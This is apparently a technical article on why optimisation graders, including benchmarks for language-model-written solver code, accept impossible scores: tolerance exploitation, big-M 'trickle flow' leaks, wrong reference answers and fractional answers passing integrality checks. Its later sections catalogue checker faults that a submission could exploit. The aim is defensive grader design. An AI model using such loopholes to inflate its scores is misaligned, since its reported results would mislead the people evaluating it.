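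### How 8,191 lower bounds erased an objective

The SCS example in JuMP's documentation began as a user's report to the solver's Julia package. It has 8,192 variables, one for each of the 2¹³ patterns of 13 plus and minus signs. The variables must be nonnegative and sum to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. At each of the 13 positions, the total for patterns with a plus must exceed the total for patterns with a minus by at least 0.9766. The objective is to minimise x₁, the variable for the all-plus pattern.

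Because the variables sum to 1, each position's constraint means that the variables for patterns with a minus in that position total at most 0.0117. There are 13 positions, so the variables for all patterns containing a minus total at most 13 × 0.0117 = 0.1521, and x₁ must be at least 0.8479.

The dual values show how much that conclusion depends on the variables being nonnegative. They are 1/2 for each of the 13 position constraints, −11/2 for the sum constraint, and k − 1 for the lower bound of a variable with k minus signs, except x₁, which has no minus signs and whose bound has a dual value of zero. When the constraints are multiplied by these values and added, the coefficient of x₁ is 13/2 − 11/2 = 1, and the coefficient of every other variable is (13 − 2k)/2 − 11/2 + (k − 1) = 0. The left-hand side is therefore exactly the objective, and the right-hand side is 6.5 × 0.9766 − 5.5 = 0.8479.

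There are C(13, k) patterns with k minus signs, so the 8,191 other lower bounds carry a total dual weight of

```
Σ C(13,k) (k − 1)  =  13 × 2¹² − (2¹³ − 1)  =  53,248 − 8,191  =  45,057
```

where k runs from 1 to 13. The first term counts all the minus signs and the second counts the patterns that contain any. The other 14 constraints add only 12 to the total.

With SCS's largest violation, 5.02 × 10⁻⁵, the gain could be at most about 2.26, far more than the 0.8479 available. Violating every lower bound by 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ would be enough to bring x₁ to zero. In the run, 8,086 variables were negative. The variables with six minus signs that JuMP prints all equal −2.58 × 10⁻⁵. If all 1,716 such variables share this value, as the symmetry of the problem suggests, they account for 1,716 × 5 × 2.58 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.22, about a quarter of the fall.

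JuMP's remedy was to lower the solver's absolute tolerance to 10⁻⁶, after which SCS returned 0.84785. This result was partly luck, because the relative tolerance stayed at 10⁻⁴ and the final residual in the log was 2.03 × 10⁻⁵. With errors of that size the ceiling is still 0.91, so a completely wrong answer would also have passed. To guarantee the objective to within 1%, no violation could exceed about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. JuMP's documentation warns that there is no direct relationship between the size of the tolerance and the quality of the solution. For linear programs, dual values give a worst-case relationship between the two, and a later section makes a similar calculation for circle packing.

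### Diagnosing an impossible score

A score beyond the reference optimum may come from a tolerance, but the program may also have printed the wrong number or solved a different problem, or the reference may be too weak. The table gives one example of each for the workshop, using a checker with a tolerance of 0.01 planks.

| Cause | Reference | Reported | Recomputed | Planks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
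| Misreported objective: the program prints an old value | £342 | £363 | £342 | 14 |
| Misread problem: the program assumes 15 planks | £342 | £370 | £370 | 15 |
| Tolerance | £342 | £342.21 | £342.21 | 14.01 |
| Reference solved only to a 2% MIP gap | £340 | £342 | £342 | 14 |
| Wrong reference: its author typed 13 planks | £321 | £342 | £342 | 14 |

**Misreported objective.** The easiest test is to recompute the objective from the submitted variables. If the result differs from the reported value, the score is invalid, whatever the reason.

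A grader that has the program but no plan can still check it by changing the model and solving again. Li and Hai list several relations that every MIP obeys. Doubling the objective's coefficients must double the optimum, and neither dropping the whole-number requirement nor deleting a constraint can make the optimum worse. If a program's reported values break one of these relations, it has a reporting or solver fault. A faulty program can still pass, since one that consistently reports pence instead of pounds obeys them all.

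If a program solves a misreading of the problem, its plan usually breaks one of the grader's constraints by far more than the tolerance. In this example, the violation is a whole plank and the tolerance is 0.01.

Omitted constraints probably produce many impossible scores. Li and Hai deleted a constraint from correct models in 846 cases, and the optimum stayed the same in 42% of them. Deleting a constraint cannot worsen the optimum, so the rest must have given a value better than the true one or no finite optimum. Their tests caught 43% of the deletions when they could use a trusted version of the constraints, but none when they had only the submitted model, because nothing in that model shows that a constraint is missing.

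Sometimes the misreading is in the literature. In *Remarks on a benchmark nonlinear constrained optimization problem*, Luo, Lei and Tang (2006) trace two completely different results for one benchmark to a citation error. If two groups have worked on different versions of a problem, testing each answer against both sets of constraints should reveal the difference.

If the recomputed objective still beats the reference and every violation is within tolerance, the grader can check whether tolerance explains the difference by repairing the plan so that it satisfies every constraint exactly. Cutting 0.01 metres of shelving from the plan in the table lowers its value to £342, which removes its advantage. If the repaired plan still beats the reference, the reference is wrong, even if the original plan also used some tolerance.

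Another way to test whether the tolerance explains the gain is to rerun the code with a tighter one. In a linear program, the largest gain the tolerance allows shrinks in proportion to it. On the g11 benchmark problem, the gain vanished when Bagheri and colleagues tightened the tolerance. When variables must be whole numbers, the gain may not shrink gradually. In the workshop example with 14.9999 planks, it stays near £7 until the tolerance falls below 0.0001, then drops to zero.

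A grader that has only an objective value can also use the ceiling to rule out tolerance as the cause. For the workshop with 14 planks, no accepted plan can earn more than £350.34. A reported value of £345 could therefore be due to tolerance, but £363 must have another cause.

**Reference solved to a MIP gap.** A strictly feasible plan that beats the reference shows that the reference was not optimal. The dual bound from the reference run helps explain why. In the table's fourth row, the solver stopped at £340 with a bound of £346.67, so £342 is a legitimate improvement. Solving the reference model again with a gap of zero would establish the optimum.

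*OptiMind* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as correct if its objective agrees with the reference to within 10⁻⁶, both relative and absolute. A reference solved to a gap of 10⁻⁴ could be off by a hundred times the relative limit, and a grader using this rule would then reject the true optimum.

**Wrong reference.** In the last row, the solver proved £321 optimal for a model with 13 planks, so its bound is also £321. A strictly feasible plan worth £342 lies well beyond that bound, which cannot happen if the bound belongs to the right problem. The reference model or its data must be wrong. (A tiny excess could still come from the solver's own tolerances in computing the bound.)

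### How often reference answers are wrong

Chen and colleagues, who train models to write optimisation code, found errors in 30–60% of the test instances in three widely used benchmarks: IndustryOR, Mamo-Complex and OptMATH. The errors include missing data, ambiguous descriptions and infeasible problems as well as wrong reference values, so the share with wrong reference values is smaller. Correcting the benchmarks took a team of specialists more than a month. On the corrected benchmarks, the same model with the same prompting scored 70–90% on average, up from 40–60%.

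In one of their examples, eight cities exchange medical supplies, and every route costs at least 1 per unit. City 2 has one unit to spare and city 6 has two, while city 0 needs one and city 3 needs two. The benchmark gave the minimum cost as 6, but the true minimum is 4, so a correct program would have appeared to beat the "optimum" by a third. Sending city 6's two units to city 3 costs 1 each, and sending city 2's unit to city 0 costs 2. No plan is cheaper, because each unit for city 3 costs at least 1 and the unit for city 0 costs at least 2, whether it comes directly from either supplier or over two or more routes.

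Another example has no feasible answer. A computer lab opens for 14 hours a day, five days a week, with six students who may each work at most two shifts. Given the hours the students are available, Monday, Wednesday and Friday need three students each, and Tuesday and Thursday need two. That makes 13 shifts, but the students can cover only 12, so any plan a grader accepts must break a rule. The CEC set has a similar problem, g20, which had no known feasible answer when the set was published. Its best-known answer is slightly infeasible.

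Reference values can still be wrong after experts correct them, at least in print. In a production problem that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate fractional answers, products A and B each earn £10 a unit and take 6 and 3 hours to make, with 40 hours available. No plan can make more than 13⅓ units, so profit cannot exceed £133.33, yet the original reference is 146.667 and the corrected one is 160. If product A earns £30 instead, the optimum is 146.667 when the two products share the storage space and 160 when the storage limit applies to A alone. The profit was therefore likely misprinted, and the two references differ because the storage rule can be read in two ways. The printed example does not show whether the released benchmark has the same error.

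Li and Hai found errors without relying on expert judgement. NL4OPT, an older benchmark of word problems, supplies a reference value and a formal annotation for each problem. Li and Hai solved each annotation twice, once with continuous variables and once with all variables whole, and compared the results with the reference value. In 18 of 207 test problems (about 9%), neither result matched. Four of the 18 reference values are −100,000, which looks like a placeholder, and another is 65,000 where the annotation gives less than 1. The reference and the annotation conflict in these 18 problems, but the comparison doesn't show which is wrong. Another 71 problems matched only when all variables were whole, so a program that read them as allowing fractions could have produced a different, possibly better, value.

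None of these studies counts how often each cause produces a score better than the reference. For ordinary word problems with moderate numbers and tolerances similar to those solvers use, tolerance usually improves a linear program's objective by only a tiny amount, while reference errors are common and can be large. When a program beats the reference by several per cent on such a problem, a misread problem or a wrong reference is more likely than tolerance to be the cause. Capping scores at the reference would remove the impossible score but would not correct a wrong reference.

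Wrong references matter more when they are also used as training data. Chen and colleagues regenerated the answers for two training sets by majority vote over 64 attempts, and 602 of 2,700 answers in one set and 577 of 2,600 in the other disagreed with the original labels. The majority vote can also be wrong, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the original label was. They then trained one model on solutions chosen to match the original labels and another on the cleaned data. Without extra hints in the prompt, the model trained on cleaned data scored 74.4% on Mamo-Complex, compared with 67.8% for the other model, but it scored only about 1.5 points higher on IndustryOR and no higher on OptMATH.

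## Integrality tolerance and big-M constraints

Solvers count a variable x as a whole number if

```
|x − nearest integer| ≤ τ
```

where τ is the integrality tolerance, usually 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ by default. JuMP demonstrates the test by fixing an integer variable at 1.000001 in HiGHS, with two settings changed so that the solver does not dispose of the model too early. HiGHS reports the model as solved and returns 1.000001. Once τ drops to 10⁻¹⁰, it reports the same model as infeasible. Because of such values, JuMP returns integer variables as floating-point numbers and leaves any rounding to the user.

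The error usually does little harm. In the workshop, a plan for 3.00001 tables and 1.99996 metres of shelving needs exactly 14 planks and earns £342.00016, about a sixtieth of a penny more than the true optimum. The error becomes harmful when a constraint multiplies the integer variable by a very large number.

### Switching a variable on and off with a large constant

Many problems include a one-time cost, such as the cost of opening a plant, that must be paid before production can start. A linear model cannot express this condition directly, so the modeller adds a variable y that must be 0 (closed) or 1 (open) and writes a big-M constraint, x ≤ My, where x is the amount produced and M is a large constant. The constraint forces x to zero when y = 0 and allows any amount up to M when y = 1.

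M has to be at least as large as any value x might need to take. A modeller who doesn't know that value has good reason to choose a huge M, because too small an M rules out valid plans and, in exact arithmetic, too large an M doesn't change the answer. *Indicator Constraints*, in the documentation for the modelling system AIMMS, gives a typical example in which a constant of 10⁹ bounds the sum of three variables.

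However, a solver only requires y to be within τ of zero, so a "closed" plant can still produce up to Mτ. In Gurobi's example, M is 10⁶ and y = 0.0000099999, which is within the default tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and allows x = 9.999. If the modeller knows that x never exceeds 1,000, M can be 10³, and the same y allows only about 0.01. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* calls this leak *trickle flow*.

The leak also occurs when a switch should be 1. A CPLEX user asked on IBM's forum about an answer that seemed to violate a constraint by 0.5. The reply, from the account SystemAdmin (2011), suggested that CPLEX had set the switch to 0.99999, which loosens the constraint by about 1 when M is about 100,000.

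The effective M is the ratio between the two coefficients, which the choice of units can hide. An example from JuMP uses the constraint 10⁻⁶·x ≤ 10⁶·y. Dividing through by 10⁻⁶ gives x ≤ 10¹²·y, so the effective M is 10¹² rather than the visible 10⁶, and a y of 10⁻⁶ lets x reach a million.

### A plant that opens for less than a penny

Suppose opening a plant costs £1,000, each unit costs £2 to make, and customers need 9 units.

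```
minimise     1000y + 2x
subject to   x ≥ 9
             x ≤ My
             y is 0 or 1
```

The plant has to open, so the true minimum is 1,000 + 2 × 9 = £1,018. Let M be 10⁶ and τ be 10⁻⁵. The answer x = 9, y = 0.000009 satisfies the big-M constraint exactly, since 10⁶ × 0.000009 = 9. Because y is within τ of zero, it also counts as a whole number. The cost is 0.009 + 18 = £18.009.

This answer is the optimum of the relaxation, so the solver can reach it in the normal course of a solve. Opening the plant costs money, so the relaxation makes y as small as the constraint permits, which is x/M. Branch and bound would normally split on a fractional y, but 0.000009 counts as 0, so the search can end at its first step with a dual bound of £18.009 and a MIP gap of zero. Gurobi says that it does not explicitly search the gray zone, but here the ordinary first step leads there anyway. Presolve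 may prevent the error by deriving a smaller M, and on a model this small it probably would. Gurobi describes its presolve as quite good at deriving such limits but notes that it may lack information that the modeller has.

The table shows how the outcome depends on M, with τ = 10⁻⁵ and every other constraint satisfied exactly.

| M | Smallest y that allows 9 units | Optimum of the relaxation | Cheapest accepted answer |
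|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | £1,018 | £1,018 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | £27 | £1,017.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.00009 | £18.09 | £1,017.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | £18.009 | £18.009 |

With M = 10³, y would have to be at least 0.009, which is 900 times the tolerance, so it could no longer count as 0. The cost in the second and third rows is a penny lower because y = 0.99999 counts as 1 and saves a hundred-thousandth of the opening cost. Between the last two rows, the accepted cost falls by almost £1,000. The drop happens at M = 900,000, where Mτ reaches the demand of 9, and there is no sign of it in the results for smaller values of M.

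The result also depends on the solver. HiGHS's default τ for MIPs is 10⁻⁶, so with M = 10⁶ a closed plant can leak only 1 unit, and HiGHS would have to open it. A grader could therefore get £1,018 from a program that calls HiGHS and £18.009 from the same equations in Gurobi. But if the company has nine such plants, each with its own switch, each can leak 1 unit in HiGHS, and together they meet the demand without any of them opening, again for £18.009.

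A grader that rewards lower costs and applies the solver's own tolerances would score the £18.009 answer far above any real plan.

### Rounding, fixing and solving again

On its own, the obvious check of rounding y to 0 only moves the error to another constraint. A change of δ in y shifts the right-hand side of x ≤ My by Mδ, so rounding 0.000009 to 0 leaves the constraint 9 ≤ 0, a violation of 9. In JuMP's version, with M = 10⁶, x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁶, rounding y produces a violation of 1.0, about a hundred million times a typical feasibility tolerance.

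Rounding still exposes the leak if the grader then checks every constraint again. But that is too harsh on honest answers whose other variables merely need a small adjustment. JuMP offers a short function that makes the adjustment:

1. Read the values of all the integer variables and round each to the nearest whole number.
2. Fix the integer variables at those values.
3. Solve the model again for the continuous variables.

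In the workshop, the function rounds 3.00001 tables to 3, and the second solve raises the shelving from 1.99996 to 2 metres. The plan is now worth exactly £342, so the repair costs almost nothing. For the plant, fixing y at 0 requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 9, so the second solve fails. This shows only that no feasible answer has the plant closed; there may still be one with the plant open.

The second solve can also succeed but give a very different objective. Suppose a subcontractor will supply units for £150 each. The leaked answer still has an objective of £18.009, but with the plant closed the company must buy all 9 units, so the repaired objective is £1,350. This is the real cost of the program's decision, and it is £332 more than the cost of opening the plant.

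Rounding y up to 1 would give the true optimum of £1,018, but it would credit the program with a decision it did not make. The grader should also run the second solve on its own copy of the constraints, since the submitted model may have faults. The second solve still uses a feasibility tolerance, but M no longer multiplies the error, so with y fixed at 0, x can exceed zero by only about 10⁻⁶.

The leak also explains the earlier JuMP example, in which HiGHS reports a model as infeasible until the user supplies x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁶ as a starting point. Presolve treats y as exactly 0, but the starting point sets y to the tolerance τ, which lets x reach Mτ = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1. With M = 10⁵, a starting point with x = 1 would need y = 10⁻⁵, ten times HiGHS's tolerance, and would fail the integrality test.

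### When M is too small

Shrinking M is also risky. Researchers have studied this risk most closely in *bilevel optimisation*, where a leader chooses first and a follower then makes the best choice for itself. For example, an investor who builds power stations has to predict how a grid operator will run them.

If the follower's problem is linear, the usual method replaces it with the conditions that its optimum must satisfy. One condition is that, for each of the follower's constraints, either the slack (the amount by which an answer stays inside the limit) or the dual value is zero. Modellers express this with a switch u and two big-M constraints, dual value ≤ Mu and slack ≤ M(1 − u). A limit on the slack often follows from physical quantities, but a limit on the dual value is much harder to guess.

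*Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms* (Pineda and Morales, 2018) shows how a bad guess can go unnoticed. In its example, the leader chooses x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y, and the follower chooses the smallest y that satisfies y ≥ 0 and x − 0.01y ≤ 1. If the leader picks x = 2, the follower has to pick y = 100, so the optimum is 102. The second constraint then has a dual value of 100, because loosening its limit by 0.01 would let the follower reduce y by 1.

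If the modeller sets M to 50 for the dual values and 200 for the slacks, the model can no longer represent a dual value of 100, and the best remaining answer is x = 1, y = 0, with an objective of 1. Power-system researchers commonly guard against this by trial and error. They solve the model, and if any value has reached its M, they raise that M and solve again. Here the largest dual value in the solver's answer is 1, far below 50, so the check does not detect the problem. Pineda and Morales ran the model in CPLEX with more than 20 combinations of settings and got an objective of 1 every time, whereas the model gives 102 with all the constants at 200.

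Making the constants much larger brings back the leak. If all the constants in the same model are 100,000, τ = 10⁻⁵, and the switch for y ≥ 0 is 0.00001, the dual value of that constraint can be 1. A dual value of 1 should mean that y is zero, but y can be as large as 99,999. The answer x = 2, y = 99,999 satisfies every constraint exactly and passes the integrality test, with an objective of 100,001. The follower is supposed to choose the smallest possible y, but the solver may accept a value almost a thousand times larger than needed.

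Checking whether a proposed M is large enough is hard in general. Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019) examined two natural tests in *There's No Free Lunch*. The first is to check that M preserves every corner of the region of permitted dual values. No efficient algorithm can do this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The second is to check that M preserves the follower's optimal dual values for every choice by the leader, which is as hard as solving the original bilevel problem. Kleinert and colleagues also warn that too small an M can produce an answer that isn't even feasible for the bilevel problem, because the follower would not make the choice it contains.

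*Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) shows that a large enough M can be computed efficiently, although Kleinert and colleagues had concluded that there was no hope of an efficient general method for either verifying or computing a correct M. This result is compatible with the difficulty of verifying M, because finding some safe value is easier than deciding whether a particular smaller value is safe. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) gives a related theorem that a sufficient M always exists if the leader's and follower's joint feasible set is closed and bounded. Neither result guarantees a small M, so an M that is safe in exact arithmetic may still be far too large for a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

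The structure of a particular problem can give a better value for M. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a method for exploring near-optimal designs of energy systems, derives its big-M constants from the problem's data. In one of its models, a group of dual values must be nonnegative and sum to 1, so none can exceed 1 and M = 1 is enough for that group.

### Remedies and their costs

**A smaller M** is the best remedy when the data support one. It removes the leak and strengthens the relaxation. In the plant's table, the first relaxation with M = 9 already gives £1,018, so there is nothing left to search. However, someone has to justify the number. If a program fixes M at 1,000 and demand rises to 1,500, the model becomes infeasible, although the real plant could meet the demand. Calculating M from the data, here by setting it equal to demand, avoids both problems.

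An **indicator constraint** is a rule such as "if y = 0 then x = 0", which the solver enforces without an M in the model. If a y of 0.000009 counts as zero, x must then be zero too, within the feasibility tolerance. Gurobi recommends indicator constraints when the modeller cannot tighten or rescale x, but warns that they often take more processing time. AIMMS considers them unwarranted where big-M constraints cause no trouble.

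The extra time comes largely from weak relaxations. If the solver leaves the rule out of the plant's relaxation, y can be exactly 0 and the first bound is £18. A single split fixes that for one plant, but with hundreds of plants the search may be very long. *On handling indicator constraints in mixed integer programming* reports classification problems that were unsolvable in practice for this reason and finds that aggressively tightening the variables' bounds is crucial to solving them. CPLEX has included one of the resulting methods since version 12.6.1.

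A solver may also convert an indicator constraint back into a big-M constraint. According to FICO, Xpress can do this during presolve, using a coefficient no larger than a set limit. The rule then holds only to within the feasibility tolerance plus the product of the integrality tolerance and that limit. If both tolerances were 10⁻⁶ and the limit 1,000, x could reach 0.001001 with the switch off. This violation is much smaller than the one in the plant example, and the user can control it, but a grader should not treat an indicator constraint in the code as proof that no violation exists.

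**Special ordered set (SOS) constraints** do a similar job. In the simplest type, the modeller lists some variables and the solver allows at most one to be non-zero. For the plant, the modeller can define w = 1 − y and put x and w in a set. Production then requires w = 0, meaning the plant is open. This formulation has no large constant, but Gurobi gives the same warning about processing time.

**A tighter τ** takes only one line of code and shrinks the leak in proportion. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* can be set as low as 10⁻⁹, at which the plant with M = 10⁶ could leak only 0.001 units. That is far below the demand of 9, but with M = 10¹⁰ the plant could leak 10 units and meet the demand while closed. A tighter tolerance also lengthens the run time, and AIMMS's *GUROBI MIP Integrality* warns that Gurobi may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the value is too small. The reply to the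 CPLEX user suggested setting the tolerance to 0, which CPLEX permits, as an alternative to indicator constraints.

For a grader, tightening the tolerance in the checker adds much less computation than tightening it in the solver, because the checker has no search to slow down. The round, fix and re-solve test removes the integrality error altogether, but it requires solving one linear program.

### False claims from neural-network verifiers

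A grader can inspect the values in a leaked answer. A solver can also wrongly claim that something does not exist, which leaves the grader with no answer to check. Research on neural-network verifiers provides well-documented cases.

These verifiers try to prove that an image classifier is *robust*, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given image alters its classification. One approach is to formulate the problem as a MIP, typically with a binary variable for each unit of the network that can be on or off. The solver minimises the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, over all permitted changes to the image. If the minimum is positive, the verifier declares the network robust for that image.

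Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier of this kind, MIPVerify, which uses Gurobi. They found images that the verifier certified as robust even though a permitted change altered the network's classification. They found such cases for several standard implementations of the same network calculations, which round differently. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* shows that a network's designer can exploit rounding errors to make the network's actual robustness very different from the computed value.

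Jia and Rinard attribute the false claims to rounding errors in both the solver and the network, which the verifier's mathematical model leaves out. A loose tolerance alone would not explain the false claims, because accepting extra answers can only lower the minimum margin, which would tend to make a verifier reject robust networks rather than approve fragile ones. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting parameters cannot fix the problem and that a verifier has to account for the rounding, or at least for its worst possible effect.

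Measuring how often verifiers make false claims is difficult because nobody knows the right answer for hard cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that addresses this problem. Its creators, the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, build some of the test cases around a counterexample that is hard to find with standard search methods. Any claim to have proved one of these cases is certainly false. A grader of optimisation code could similarly include problems with a known feasible answer that is hard to find, and check whether any program reports them as infeasible.

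## Fractional solutions accepted as whole-number solutions

A big-M constraint can turn an error of 0.000009 in one variable into a large saving. A cruder shortcut, which doesn't require a large constant, is to solve the relaxation and submit the fractional answer as if it were a whole-number one. This can happen by accident if the code omits a single declaration, because most modelling languages treat variables as continuous by default.

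### Why the relaxation is faster and never scores worse

Suppose a hiker can carry 8 kg and has three items to choose from. They weigh 5, 4 and 3 kg and are worth 10, 7 and 5 points.

```
maximise     10x₁ + 7x₂ + 5x₃
subject to   5x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₃ ≤ 8
             x₁, x₂, x₃ are each 0 or 1
```

This is a *knapsack problem*. The best choice is the first and third items, which weigh exactly 8 kg and are worth 15. The first and second together weigh 9 kg, and the second and third are worth only 12.

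The relaxation lets the hiker take part of an item. The best solution is then easy to find by packing the items in order of value per kilogram (2, 1.75 and 1.67) and cutting the first one that doesn't fit. The hiker takes the first item and three quarters of the second, for a total value of 15.25. The optimum of a relaxation can't be worse than the true optimum, and here it is 0.25 better.

The fractional solution also takes less computation. Ranking 50 items takes almost no time, whereas 50 items have more than 10¹⁵ possible subsets. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OPT-Engine*, a benchmark with problems of adjustable size, that the computation needed for exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of items. Solvers avoid most of that search, but branch and bound starts by solving the relaxation, so finding a whole-number solution this way takes at least as much work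 as finding the fractional one.

*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm design for large problems, scores speed as well as solution quality. A program passes one of its measures only if it returns a feasible solution within 1% of Gurobi's reference value and runs at least as fast as the reference. A second measure divides the difference between two programs' objective values by the larger value, and the better program gets a positive score. On this measure, a relaxed answer of 15.25 would score +0.016 against Gurobi's 15. The benchmark therefore relies on its feasibility check to keep relaxed answers from winning on both speed and value.

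The relaxation gains 1.7% in the knapsack example, but the gain can be far larger. *What is the Best Way to Do Something?* (2025), a tutorial on discrete optimisation, describes a shopper who must get enough potassium from apples and oranges at the lowest cost. The best whole-number purchase is two apples for $0.98. The optimum of the relaxation is about 1.013 oranges for about $0.51. A checker with an integrality tolerance of 0.02 would count that as one orange and accept a cost of roughly half the true minimum, although one orange falls 1.3% short of the requirement.

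### How the gain depends on the tolerance

With τ = 0.1, a checker rejects the knapsack's relaxed answer (1, 0.75, 0) because 0.75 is too far from 1. But it accepts (1, 0.075, 0.9), which weighs 5 + 0.3 + 2.7 = 8 kg and scores 10 + 0.525 + 4.5 = 15.025.

The gain comes from replacing a little of the third item with some of the second. Cutting the third item by τ frees 3τ kilograms and loses 5τ points. The freed weight is enough for 3τ/4 of the second item, worth 5.25τ points, so the net gain is 0.25τ. The table gives the best accepted answer for several tolerances, assuming the checker enforces the weight limit exactly and allows no variable below 0 or above 1.

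| τ | Best accepted answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | (1, 0.0000075, 0.99999) | 15.0000025 |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.0075, 0.99) | 15.0025 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.075, 0.9) | 15.025 |
| 0.12 | (0.896, 0.88, 0) | 15.12 |
| 0.25 or more | (1, 0.75, 0) | 15.25 |

The gain jumps nearly fivefold between τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.12. The first two items together weigh 9 kg, so the hiker can't take both, but eight-ninths of each would weigh exactly 8 kg in total. Once τ reaches 1/9, the checker counts both as packed, and the best score becomes 15 + τ. From τ = 0.25 upwards, the checker accepts the relaxation's optimum, so the score can't rise any further.

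On one side of the jump, the answer (1, 0.075, 0.9) rounds to the true optimum, so the program found the right plan but slightly overstated its value. On the other side, (0.896, 0.88, 0) rounds to a 9 kg load, which the hiker can't carry. The round, fix and re-solve test from the previous section separates the two cases.

The gain in this example is negligible at a solver's default tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 or 0.1, chosen to allow for rounding error, is far looser than rounding error requires.

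### Faults in the integrality check

The simplest fault is a τ that is too loose, and a relative τ can be too loose even when it looks small. If the checker allows an error of 10⁻⁵ times the variable's value, every number above 50,000 counts as whole, because no number is more than 0.5 from the nearest integer.

Some checkers test how far each variable is from the nearest whole number but don't check its limits. With τ = 0.1, such a checker accepts the knapsack answer (1.06, 0, 0.9). This answer weighs 8 kg and scores 15.1, and its gain is four times that of the best answer that respects the limit of 1.

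A worse fault is to round the variables for one test and use the raw values for another. Suppose the grader rounds the submitted values before checking that they are whole numbers, so the check always passes. If it then uses the raw values for the weight limit and the score, (1, 0.75, 0) is accepted with a score of 15.25, whatever τ is.

The problem gets worse if the grader also tests the weight limit on the rounded copy but still computes the score from the raw values. The answer (1.49, 0.49, 1.49) rounds to (1, 0, 1), which weighs 8 kg and passes every test, including the limits of 0 and 1. The score from the raw values is 25.78, far above even the relaxation's optimum, because the grader applies no constraints to those values. The grader should use the same set of values for every test and for the objective.

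Rounding in printed output can hide fractions before grading. A program that prints its variables without decimals shows (1, 0.75, 0) as 1, 1, 0. If it prints the objective the same way, 15.25 becomes 15 and matches the reference exactly. Chen and colleagues list rounding inconsistencies in evaluation among the faults they found in published benchmarks. Their grader adds a statement that prints the solver's objective value with a unique tag, so the submitted program's output format doesn't matter.

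Finally, the problem statement may omit the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. In an NL4OPT problem that appears in *Solver-Informed RL* (2025), a company must deliver at least 200 large tyres. A plane carries 10 tyres for $1,000 a trip and a truck carries 6 for $700. The budget is $22,000, plane trips can't outnumber truck trips, and the aim is to make as few trips as possible. The optimal solution to the relaxation is 12.5 trips by each, 25 in all. With whole trips the minimum is 26, for example 12 by plane and 14 by truck. The question is how many trips the company should make, but the text includes no requirement that trips be whole. In the sample response printed with the problem, the written model omits the whole-number requirement, but the code declares both variables as integers.

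### Matching the objective value is too weak a test

A grader that compares only the objective value can miss a wrong variable type. If the hiker can carry 9 kg, the first two items fit exactly. The relaxation and the whole-number problem then both give 17, so a program with continuous variables passes. With the original 8 kg limit, the same program packs a fraction of an item, which is impossible.

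*OptArgus* makes this criticism more generally. It treats an output as correct only if the mathematical model accurately expresses the problem description and the solver code faithfully implements that model. It does not count equivalent formulations as errors. It lists 83 error types (18 for objectives, 18 for variables, 31 for constraints and 16 for implementation), and one of its lead examples is a count that the program treats as continuous.

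Specialists labelled 6,292 language-model outputs for the *OptArgus* benchmark. Among outputs whose objective value matched the reference, up to 31.1% still contained an error, depending on the model. This maximum covers every type of error, so it is weak evidence of how often variable types are wrong.

*OptMATH* (2025) reports a more reassuring figure. Its pipeline has a language model describe a known optimisation model in words, turns the description back into a model, and keeps the description if the two optimal values agree. The paper acknowledges that different problems can share an optimal value, but a manual check of 1% of the data found the accepted items 99.6% accurate. This is compatible with the *OptArgus* result because *OptMATH* checked descriptions written from correct models, whereas *OptArgus* examined language models' attempts at solving problems, which contain more mistakes.

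Value matching remains common. *PEARL* (2026), which trains language models to test and revise their code with a solver, checks the objective value on eight benchmarks and lists as a limitation that solver-based validation is only partial.

### Which answers the benchmarks accept

*OptMATH* goes further than ignoring variable types. It reports that, during evaluation, ambiguous problem statements made it hard for language models to tell whether a variable was integer or continuous. It therefore uses a substitution rule, under which a program passes if its optimal value matches the reference under either assumption. In the tyre problem, a program that answers 25 passes against a reference of 26, because its model gives 26 once the variables become integers. A correct program also passes if the reference came from the relaxation.

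Under this rule, a fractional answer scores the same as a correct whole-number one, so the mistake is not penalised. The rule may still fail some programs that make this mistake, if the grader switches the type of all the variables together. Suppose the workshop from the first section has 14.5 planks. The best plan is 3 tables and 2.5 metres of shelving, for £352.50. The optimum is £362.50 if every variable is continuous and £342 if every variable is whole. A program that declared every variable continuous would fail because neither total matches £352.50, although only the tables and benches have the wrong type. Mixed problems like this make up 68% of *OptMATH*'s own benchmark.

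*Solver-Informed RL* follows *OptMATH* in ignoring variable-type errors when it evaluates programs, but gives a different reason. It reports that, on review, the variables in these cases typically stood for time or similar quantities, which can reasonably be either whole or fractional. The training reward, as defined in the paper, does not make this exception. It gives credit for an answer within 0.01 of the reference, so a tyre program that reported 25 would earn no accuracy reward against a reference of 26.

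The same paper also uses variable types as evidence of correctness. One of its voting methods chooses among several attempts at a problem by counting agreement on the objective value, the number of binary and integer variables, and whether the problem is a maximisation. With five attempts from a small model, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 45.0% with this method and 42.2% with voting on the objective value alone. The result suggests that the added details help in choosing an attempt, but the paper doesn't separate the effect of variable types from that of the direction of optimisation.

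*LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (2024) introduces MAMO, which compares only values. The paper lists failure to recognise variable types among the most common modelling errors. Its example is a travelling-salesman model that declares its variables as general integers instead of binary, but the model also limits each variable to between 0 and 1, so the two declarations are equivalent. The model's actual error is its contradictory constraints, which leave it with no solution under either declaration.

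Chen and colleagues handled this question problem by problem when they cleaned IndustryOR, Mamo-Complex and OptMATH. They corrected the reference value for some problems, added a sentence to others stating that the variables are whole numbers, and supplied two reference values where both the whole-number and fractional readings were reasonable.

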